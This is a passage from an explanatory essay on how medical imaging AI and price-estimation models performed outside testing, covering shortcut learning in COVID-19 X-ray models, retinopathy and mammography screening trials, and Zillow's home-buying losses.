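In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models in the same way to see what the models learned. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict COVID-19, including the style of the left and right markers and the arrows on the published figures.

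DeGrave and colleagues found an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources as the training data, but 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain, so the model lost about half of its advantage over chance. They then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These models generalised no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The Spanish negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

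Editing the images gave more direct evidence. In one pair of X-rays, the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The infected patient's probability stayed above 98% after the marker swap, so the model also relied on other features.

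Shortcuts explain the drop between datasets better than differences in the severity of cases do. Published figures tend to show striking cases, so a model that had learned real signs of disease from them might fail on patients with milder infections. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The models may also have used some real signs. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, it changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders.

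Even the 0.76 may overstate how well the model could detect infection from the lungs, because external validation may miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. The posture of infected patients, for example, differed from that of uninfected patients in a similar way in both.

A systematic review of early research on COVID-19 imaging found similar problems on a large scale. Its search for models that used chest X-rays or CT scans returned 2,212 papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020. The reviewers kept 320 after reading the full texts, but only 62 of these described their methods well enough for a detailed assessment. The reviewers concluded that none of the models in those 62 papers was of potential clinical use.

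The reviewers found that 55 of the papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. In 48 papers, the test data came only from the source used for development. Sixteen papers used pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as a comparison group, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. The reviewers excluded the other 258 papers for poor documentation, so the review doesn't show that the models in those papers were bad.

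Few of these models seem to have reached patients. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, reported evidence that several hospitals had deployed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave, who worked there, thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. There was no complete information on deployments to check this against.

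Some researchers tested models on patients as they arrived. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) cites two such prospective studies, one of them in emergency departments. Prospective studies are stronger tests than studies on old images, but doctors didn't necessarily act on the models' output.

A model can also become less accurate at the institution that built it. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report an AUC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 model on X-rays from February 2020 to February 2021. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set, which ran until January 2022 and came from the same institution. A shortcut is only one possible cause, since the disease and the patients also changed over that time.

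### Subgroups and equal scores

Some shortcuts exist in nearly every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. Zech and colleagues warned that a model might learn to detect the drain, which is much easier to see than a small collapse. The model would then do well at any hospital that treats the condition with drains, but could miss a collapsed lung in a newly arrived patient who has no drain yet.

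In a hypothetical test set, 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have already been treated with a drain. The model flags 76 of these 80 but only 10 of the 20 untreated patients. Its reported sensitivity is 86%, but it is 50% for the untreated patients, who are the ones a warning would help.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, examines this kind of problem. Hidden stratification means that a single label covers several groups of patients and the model does much worse on some of them. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large public datasets when the researchers excluded images showing drains.

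An expert can sometimes find these groups by adding more detailed labels or by looking for patterns in the errors. The usual check is to compare results across recorded categories such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this check can't detect problems caused by unrecorded differences in the images themselves. Some training methods aim to improve results for the worst-off group, but according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), they generally require developers to know or approximate the groups first.

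*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought wide attention to a related problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, suppose nearly every X-ray of a collapsed lung in a dataset also shows a chest drain. One model may rely on the drain and another on the edge of the lung, and both may be 90% accurate. The test gives a developer no reason to prefer either, although only the second will work on untreated patients. Underspecification differs from hidden stratification, in which a single model performs differently on different groups of patients.

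### The best model on average

Earlier studies often found that models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on unfamiliar data. Many researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts were rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that average results can hide such shortcuts.

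Researchers trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections, and the 71,433 new test images came from a single institution that had not contributed to those collections. Across the models, accuracy on the familiar images and accuracy on the new ones had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for sets of new images on which models that did better on familiar images tended to do worse. On a set of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.46, and on a set of 50,000 it was −0.83.

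The search alone does not explain the result. The researchers chose the images using some of the models and calculated the correlations on others. In random sets of the same size, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. The "No Finding" label was also about as common in the selected images as in the full set.

An invented example with two models and two groups of patients shows how an average can conceal such a reversal.

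| | Share of patients | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| Group 2 | 25% | 90% | 60% |
| All patients | 100% | 82.5% | 78% |

Model B is slightly more accurate for three-quarters of the patients, but model A has the better average because it is much more accurate for the other quarter. If every error does equal harm, the hospital should still choose model A. If errors in group 1 are more dangerous, model B may be the better choice, but the hospital can't tell this from the overall accuracy.

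Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range covers several kinds of data, and the 75% is for chest X-rays. Her claim is stronger than the correlations support, because they describe a tendency across many models, and the single best model need not be the worst on those images. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences in accuracy, which could be less than a percentage point even at a correlation of −0.99.

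A hospital would also struggle to recognise the affected patients. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the selected images differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how often they showed medical devices. They also found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But the differences between the selected images and the full set could be modest. For example, 68% of the selected images had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all images. The researchers needed labelled images from the new institution and a large collection of models to find the selected set.

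The study did not test a remedy, but it did evaluate general vision-language models, which connect images with text, without training them for this task. These models' accuracy on the familiar images correlated with their accuracy on the selected ones at 0.94. The researchers caution that this is not evidence of robustness, because both sets may have been new to these models or both may have been in their training data.

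### Attempts to remove shortcuts

The most obvious remedy is to show the model only the lungs. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify the resulting image. The areas that most influenced the classification included those that radiologists considered important, but Bassi and Attux still found bias from the source databases. This fits Zech and colleagues' finding that a model can identify the hospital from most parts of an X-ray.

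Collecting the positive and negative images in the same way is more promising. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check whether developers have succeeded. The researchers trained networks to recognise technical properties, such as sharpness or contrast, using only X-rays without abnormalities so that the networks could not learn signs of disease. They then ran the networks on COVID-19 datasets. If a network can separate the positive from the negative images, the property it recognises is a potential shortcut.

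COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. The researchers found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A developer can check a dataset for such shortcuts before training a diagnostic model, but will find only the kinds they think to test for.

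## Screening software for eye disease and breast cancer, from reader tests to field trials

The chest X-ray models did poorly at new hospitals largely because they had learned the wrong features. Screening software can also do poorly in practice even when it recognises the disease well, because screening involves more than reading stored images. Google's system for diabetic eye disease was highly accurate on clear photographs but rejected many of the photographs nurses took in Thai clinics. Older software for mammograms (breast X-rays) marked most overlooked tumours in a test but did not make the radiologists who used it more accurate.

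### A test on readable photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents this. People with diabetes therefore need regular screening even if they see well. A nurse or technician photographs the retina, and a specialist checks the photograph for signs such as leaking or blocked vessels, but specialists are scarce in many countries. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

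In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained Google's first version on 128,175 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists (eye doctors) had graded. They tested it on 9,963 photographs from US screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each test photograph, and the majority verdict became its label. The task was to find referable disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy or signs of swelling at the centre of the retina.

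The AUC was 0.99 on both sets. At the threshold meant for screening, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity was 93.4% on the US photographs, and the French results were similar. This was a good test in several respects. The photographs came from many clinics and several kinds of camera, none of the training images came from France, and the researchers had not added extra cases of disease to the test sets.

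But these figures cover only the photographs that the doctors considered readable. In the US set, the researchers left out 1,158 of 9,946 photographs (12%) for poor quality. When they kept these photographs and treated an unreadable one as a reason for referral, the sensitivity barely changed, at 96.7%, but the specificity fell to 84.0%. False alarms would rise from 66 to 160 for every 1,000 photographs that did not call for a referral. The extra false alarms presumably came from photographs that the doctors could read but the software could not. The article reports this result in full, but its abstract gives only the figures for readable photographs.

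A later test used 25,326 readable photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity for the software, and 74% sensitivity and 98% specificity for human graders. The South China Morning Post's article *Google launches AI health service in Thailand* gave the system's accuracy as 95%, compared with 74% for opticians or eye doctors. The 74% appears to be the graders' sensitivity. If 10% of patients have referable disease, these figures mean that the graders and the software are both right about 96% of the time. The software's advantage was that it missed 3 in 100 cases of referable disease, while the graders missed 26.

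### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 Thai clinics. Before the system arrived, nurses emailed batches of normal-looking photographs to an eye doctor and usually got the results one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity. Some hoped the system would back up their readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

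The software could in principle give a result within ten minutes, but MIT Technology Review reported that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had designed it to reject any photograph below a certain quality, because a blur or a dark area can hide signs of disease. Google had trained it on high-quality images, but the nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour.

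Patients whose photographs the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing it.

Rejected photographs can greatly increase the number of people referred without referable disease. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 80 of whom have referable disease, and refers anyone whose photograph the software rejects as unreadable. If the software rejects 200 photographs, at the same rate for people with and without referable disease, the clinic refers 184 people without it because of rejected photographs. If the software performs as well on the other 800 people as it did on the readable US photographs, it wrongly refers about 49 more. Rejected photographs would then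 account for nearly four-fifths of the people referred without referable disease, but the published specificity of 93.4% leaves them out.

Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the system had to upload each photograph for analysis. One nurse, quoted by MIT Technology Review, said patients had arrived at dawn but the clinic screened only ten in its first two hours.

The researchers solved part of the problem without changing the model. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020), a user-experience researcher at Google, explains that they amended the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed each refused photograph alongside the patient's medical record and decided whether the patient needed to travel. Beede also found that when the system worked well, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner.

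### Accuracy in Thailand and India

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the system's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites. Their article came out two years after the study of the nurses, but they collected their data between December 2018 and March 2020. Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside an accuracy study, apparently this one. The refused photographs and the good accuracy therefore seem to come from much the same deployment, rather than from a failure and a later repair.

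The study covered 7,651 patients. The software graded their photographs on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. Measured against a separate panel of specialists, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% for vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Both had a specificity of about 95%. This is strong evidence that the software can read photographs from ordinary clinics as well as a specialist can. However, 31.5% of the patients received a referral, for reasons that included unreadable photographs and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy.

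Yuan and Lee (2022), in their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven". For example, a patient who gets the result immediately may be more likely to attend a follow-up appointment, but the study had not shown this. An accurate referral also does little good if no specialist is available to treat the patient.

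A larger deployment in India gives a better idea of routine use. Aravind Eye Hospitals has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu with the system. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The table compares the main results, but the studies defined disease differently, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

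| | US test set (2016) | Thai clinics (2018–2020) | Indian clinics (2019–2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease counted | Referable | Vision-threatening | Sight-threatening |
| Sensitivity | 97.5% | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 93.4% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| Photographs doctors found unreadable | 12% | – | 13% |
| Photographs the software refused | – | Over 20% | 21% |

In India, the software graded four patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages, as only moderate, but still referred them because moderate disease qualifies for referral. It failed to refer 3.7% of the wider group with sight-threatening disease. These results may slightly overstate the software's accuracy because the researchers kept only photographs on which three ophthalmologists could agree.

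The software still rejected 947 photographs in the sample that doctors could read, more than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy. Among patients over 60, it rejected almost a third. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set the quality threshold high to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each hospital could in principle change it. A lower threshold would spare some patients a trip but might cause the software to miss more disease. A hospital where specialists can review rejected photographs remotely has less reason to take that risk.

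Google is still expanding the programme. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report more than one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. Google has also licensed the model to three companies that aim to provide six million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, subject to local approval. But *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most evidence on AI for retinopathy still concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes. Accurate screening should prevent some blindness where patients can get treatment, but accuracy studies can't show how much.

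### Computer-aided detection for mammograms

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial software for computer-aided detection in mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker. It marked spots that resembled a tumour or a cluster of calcium deposits, which can be an early sign of cancer. A radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram unaided, then look at the marks and examine any spot she had overlooked. If radiologists followed this procedure, the software could add findings but not remove any.

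Warren Burhenne and colleagues published the central evidence in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (2000). They collected earlier mammograms from 427 women whose breast cancer was later found at screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms had already looked suspicious enough to recall the woman for further tests. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%. The researchers concluded that it could have reduced missed cancers by that proportion. They also followed 14 radiologists and found no increase in the share of women recalled after the software was introduced.

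The 77% was an upper limit. It could be reached only if radiologists recognised every missed cancer that the software marked, and nobody had tested whether they would. The study of recall rates involved radiologists at work, but it did not establish whether they found more cancers.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying an extra fee for computer-aided detection in 2001. By 2008, radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

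Two large studies compared actual screening results with and without the software. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted the software during that time, so the study could compare their results before and after adoption. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it.

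| | Fenton, before | Fenton, after | Lehman, without | Lehman, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the 2007 study, the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity was too large for that. The fall meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies, in which a doctor removes a tissue sample for testing, rose by 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found hardly changed.

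Early software, film mammograms and radiologists' inexperience with the marks do not seem to be the main reasons for the earlier poor results, because the 2015 study also found little benefit in digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when the software was already common. Specificity was no longer worse with the software, so radiologists may have learned to ignore false marks, but sensitivity was no better. The software did help find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts (1.2 compared with 0.9 cases per 1,000), but not more cancers overall.

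Neither study was randomised, and facilities that bought the software may have differed from others. Lehman and colleagues therefore also looked at radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and others without it. Their odds of detecting a cancer were 47% lower with the software. For a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided, this would mean finding about 78%, with a margin of error from 67% to almost no change from the unaided rate. The software may therefore have done little harm, but a large benefit is unlikely.

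### Why marking suspicious spots did not help

Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so nearly all marks are false. Suppose 1,000 women attend, five have cancer, and a radiologist finds four of the cancers unaided. The software has a 77% chance of marking the fifth, but it also puts two false marks on each woman's mammogram. The radiologist must consider about 2,000 false marks and at most one useful mark. If she acts on only 1.5% of the false marks, she will recall 30 more women, about as many as in the 2007 study. If she dismisses almost every mark, she avoids these recalls but will probably dismiss the useful mark too. The test of the 115 overlooked cancers could not reveal this problem because every case in it was a cancer.

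A mark also helps with only some mistakes. If a radiologist missed a tumour because she never looked at that spot, a mark could draw her attention to it. But if she saw the spot and judged it harmless, she has little reason to reconsider because of a mark after seeing so many false ones.

Some radiologists may also have used the software differently than its makers intended. A radiologist who looks at the marks first, or searches less carefully because she expects the software to catch what she misses, is more likely to overlook an unmarked cancer. This would explain why radiologists who worked both with and without the software had lower sensitivity with it, although the study didn't observe how they read the images.

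Experiments with newer tools make this explanation more plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence that radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even doctors trained in how AI works followed bad advice. In a colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Sánchez cautions that these studies were small or not randomised, so they don't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

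### The Swedish trial

Modern AI systems learn to recognize cancer from large collections of mammograms, but their early test results were open to some of the same doubts. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review that compared AI with radiologists. In reader studies, where radiologists interpret a selected set of images for research, AI had an AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. But AI and radiologists performed similarly when AI was compared with radiologists' original decisions on consecutive screening patients. Radiologists may do worse in reader studies because the mix of cases is unusual and their readings don't affect patients' care.

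The MASAI trial tested whether such a system improves screening when radiologists use it in their daily work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram.

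According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI program, Transpara, sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. It also showed the radiologists information to support their decisions on individual images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Using one reader instead of two for 90% of examinations cuts the number of readings by 45%, which accounts for the 44% fall in reading workload.

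| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram, while others were not or grew quickly afterwards. The researchers followed the women after screening to count these cancers, so the trial could show whether radiologists with AI found more cancers and whether fewer appeared later. The evidence for the 1998 software had not established either effect.

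The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to check that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result just meets that standard. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that halving the number of readers for most mammograms did not cause many more missed cancers, but the trial does not prove that AI reduced them. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* went too far in describing the trial as the first to show that AI improves the outcomes of patients with breast cancer.

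The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but its meaning depends on which additional cancers the radiologists found. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

Sensitivity with AI = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would have raised the sensitivity to 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the additional cancers found. The radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening.

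Finding such a cancer early may still save a woman's life, because it may be smaller and easier to treat than it would be two years later. But some of these cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman and she is treated unnecessarily. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), though the researchers report these counts only descriptively. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Measuring either would require following the women for much longer.

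The result may also depend on the setting. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. The trial also recorded no data on race or ethnicity. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose with AI in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar. Neither study assigned women at random, but they make it less likely that the Swedish increase in detection was specific to one programme.

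The labour saving will not apply everywhere. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic there has no second reading to drop. It would mainly use the AI to support that one reader, as it did with the older software. The Swedish trial can't show how well this would work, because it compared AI support with reading by two radiologists and did not separate the effect of the AI's advice from that of its choice of which mammograms needed a second reading.

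## Zillow's home-buying programme and its price estimates

Zillow, a US property website, bought thousands of homes between 2018 and 2021 with the help of models that estimated their prices, and closed the programme after heavy losses. When a buyer bases its offers on such a model, owners are more likely to accept if the model has valued their home too highly, so the buyer tends to acquire the homes the model overvalued.

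### Error rates for listed and unlisted homes

Zillow publishes an estimate of market value, the Zestimate, for 116 million US homes. A neural network calculates it from data such as tax records, past sales, location and the number of bedrooms. Zillow reports how far its estimates are from actual sale prices. Half of the estimates miss by less than the median error and half by more. These are the national figures from July 2025:

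| | Homes listed for sale | Other homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homes with an estimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |
| Median error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of the sale price | 84.0% | 38.7% |
| Within 10% | 95.4% | 62.7% |
| Within 20% | 98.8% | 83.2% |

The median errors were almost the same in March 2022, soon after the programme closed, at 1.9% and 6.9%.

Estimates for listed homes are more accurate mainly because the model can use the listing. This includes the asking price, according to The Close, a website for estate agents. The asking price is a strong clue because an owner and usually an agent have seen the home and chosen a price they hope to get. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) reports that in five US housing markets from 2013 to 2018, the middle half of homes sold for between 6.2% below the first asking price and exactly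 that price. Using the first asking price as the estimate would therefore have given a median error of roughly 3%.

This is fine for visitors to the website, but a company that makes offers to owners before they list has no asking price to work with. Relying on the 1.83% figure would be the same mistake as overlooking data leakage. The 7% figure is closer to the company's task, although the company can also ask the owner for details and have its staff review the price. Zillow's actual error on its offers was probably between the two figures.

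### How Zillow Offers worked and closed

Zillow launched its home-buying service, Zillow Offers, in 2018. An owner asked for a price online, and the company made a cash offer based on an algorithm and the judgement of its pricing analysts. It then renovated and resold the homes it bought. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, short for instant buyers. They appeal to owners who want to avoid a conventional sale, which took about 90 days on average in the markets Buchak and colleagues studied.

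Zillow (2021) told investors on an earnings call that its home-buying business had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company had tested its ability to make these forecasts using historical data and simulations. It aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold, because it wanted to earn money from a service, not from betting on house prices.

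According to Fortune (2022), Zillow made a record profit of $52 million in the first quarter of 2021 and then sped up its purchases. It bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter, over twice as many as in the first. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 18 October Zillow announced that it would stop buying homes for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs.

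In its results that day, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy. The division that held the homes lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

The write-down averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes bought that quarter. Bloomberg had reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the write-down was about 8% of a typical home's price. This is only a rough guide to the pricing error, because the write-down calculation also deducted expected selling costs.

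### Which owners accept an offer

An estimate can be right on average across all homes and still be too high on the homes a company buys. Suppose an iBuyer offers exactly its estimate, and the estimate's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Half of the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, so a median error of 2% implies a standard deviation of

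σ = 2% / 0.674 ≈ 3%

Now suppose every owner knows what their home is worth and accepts only an offer above that. The company then buys only the homes it has overvalued. The average error on those homes is

E[error | error > 0] = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

which is about 2.4%. With a median error of 7%, the standard deviation is about 10.4% and the average overpayment about 8.3%. On a $400,000 home, that is around $33,000. This is adverse selection, a term economists use when the better-informed side of a market accepts mainly the deals that are bad for the other side. Buying more homes does not help, because the overpayments have no underpayments to offset them.

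Owners often know facts about their homes that a price model misses. Mind Matters (2021) gives the example of a neighbour with pit bulls and with cars on blocks in the front yard. *iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, points out that quick offers make the problem worse because they leave little time for inspection, so the iBuyer has to rely partly on the seller's description.

Unlike the owners in this calculation, most real owners do not know exactly what their home would fetch, and some will accept less to sell quickly, for instance because they have a new job in another city. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable homes, or about $9,000 less on average. The iBuyers then resold the homes for about 5% more than they had paid, before costs. In ordinary times, therefore, iBuyers did not overpay on average.

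A discount does not solve the problem if the estimates are too inaccurate. If all owners will give up 3.6% of their home's value for a quick sale, and the iBuyer lowers every offer by 3.6%, the same half of owners will accept. The iBuyer then pays an average of 1.2% less than the homes are worth if its median error is 2%, but still overpays by 4.7% if its median error is 7%.

The iBuyers seem to have understood this risk. Even in cities where they were active, they bought no homes in the quarter of the market that was hardest to price, and among the homes they did buy, their returns were lowest on those that were harder to price. Buchak and colleagues also fitted an economic model of the market to the data and estimated the typical hidden flaw at only $1,490, or 0.6% of the average iBuyer purchase price. This suggests that adverse selection normally cost iBuyers much less than 8.3%, although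 even a small loss per home matters when profits are this thin.

The normal distribution slightly understates the worst case. With a median error of 7%, it implies that about 5% of estimates miss by more than 20%, but according to Zillow's figures for unlisted homes, 17% do. Well-informed owners would gain most from these large errors, but an analyst is also most likely to notice them before the company makes an offer.

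### Today's price and the price at resale

The Zestimate is an estimate of what a home is worth today. Zillow Offers needed to know what a home would sell for after renovation, so its predictions could also be wrong about how much prices would change in the meantime. A low published error rate for the Zestimate is no evidence that the company could predict that change.

Buying many homes also does less to reduce the second error. Suppose a company buys 1,000 homes at $400,000 each. If its errors about current values are independent, with a standard deviation of 10.4%, and owners accept its offers at random, the average error will typically be about 0.3%. But if the company expects prices to rise by 6% before it resells and they rise by only 2%, it will receive about 4% less than it expected on every home, or $16 million less in total, and can lose money even though prices rose.

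Delays make such a miss more likely. Zillow bought three times as many homes as it sold in the third quarter of 2021 and couldn't renovate them fast enough, so it held them longer than planned.

### Explanations for the losses

Zillow blamed forecasting. "Unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated," said Rich Barton, its chief executive, in the announcement. The company's results on resold homes partly support him. Zillow made 5.76% on them in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth, so it missed its two-point target in both directions. Adverse selection of constant strength would not explain the unexpected gain, so something must have changed between spring and autumn.

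Changes in house prices partly explain what happened. An executive said on the earnings call that Zillow's forecasts had not kept up with the rapid rise in prices early in the year, when the company decided to buy faster. Prices then rose much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid too much. This was a case of distribution shift, because the historical data used in Zillow's tests contained no similar market.

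Zillow's managers may also have raised the offers. Employees called the drive to catch up with Opendoor, its larger rival, "Project Ketchup". *What Went Wrong With Zillow* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, cites people familiar with the matter who said the company had offered well above the market value estimated by its algorithm and analysts. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's price, according to a 2024 court order in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026).

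In the worst case described above, with a median error of 7%, raising every offer by 7% would increase the share of owners who accept from 50% to 75%. The average overpayment would rise from 8.3% to 11.4%. Because the company would also buy 50% more homes, its total overpayment would roughly double.

The allegation is plausible, but the court was deciding whether the shareholders could sue as a group, not whether they were right. Zillow's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) does not deny the manual adjustments and describes them as a way to keep up with rising prices. They would have been a reasonable correction in the spring, when the model's forecasts were too low, but would have become expensive if managers kept adding to the price after growth had slowed. The brief also maintains that the pricing models improved that year, but not enough to make the business viable.

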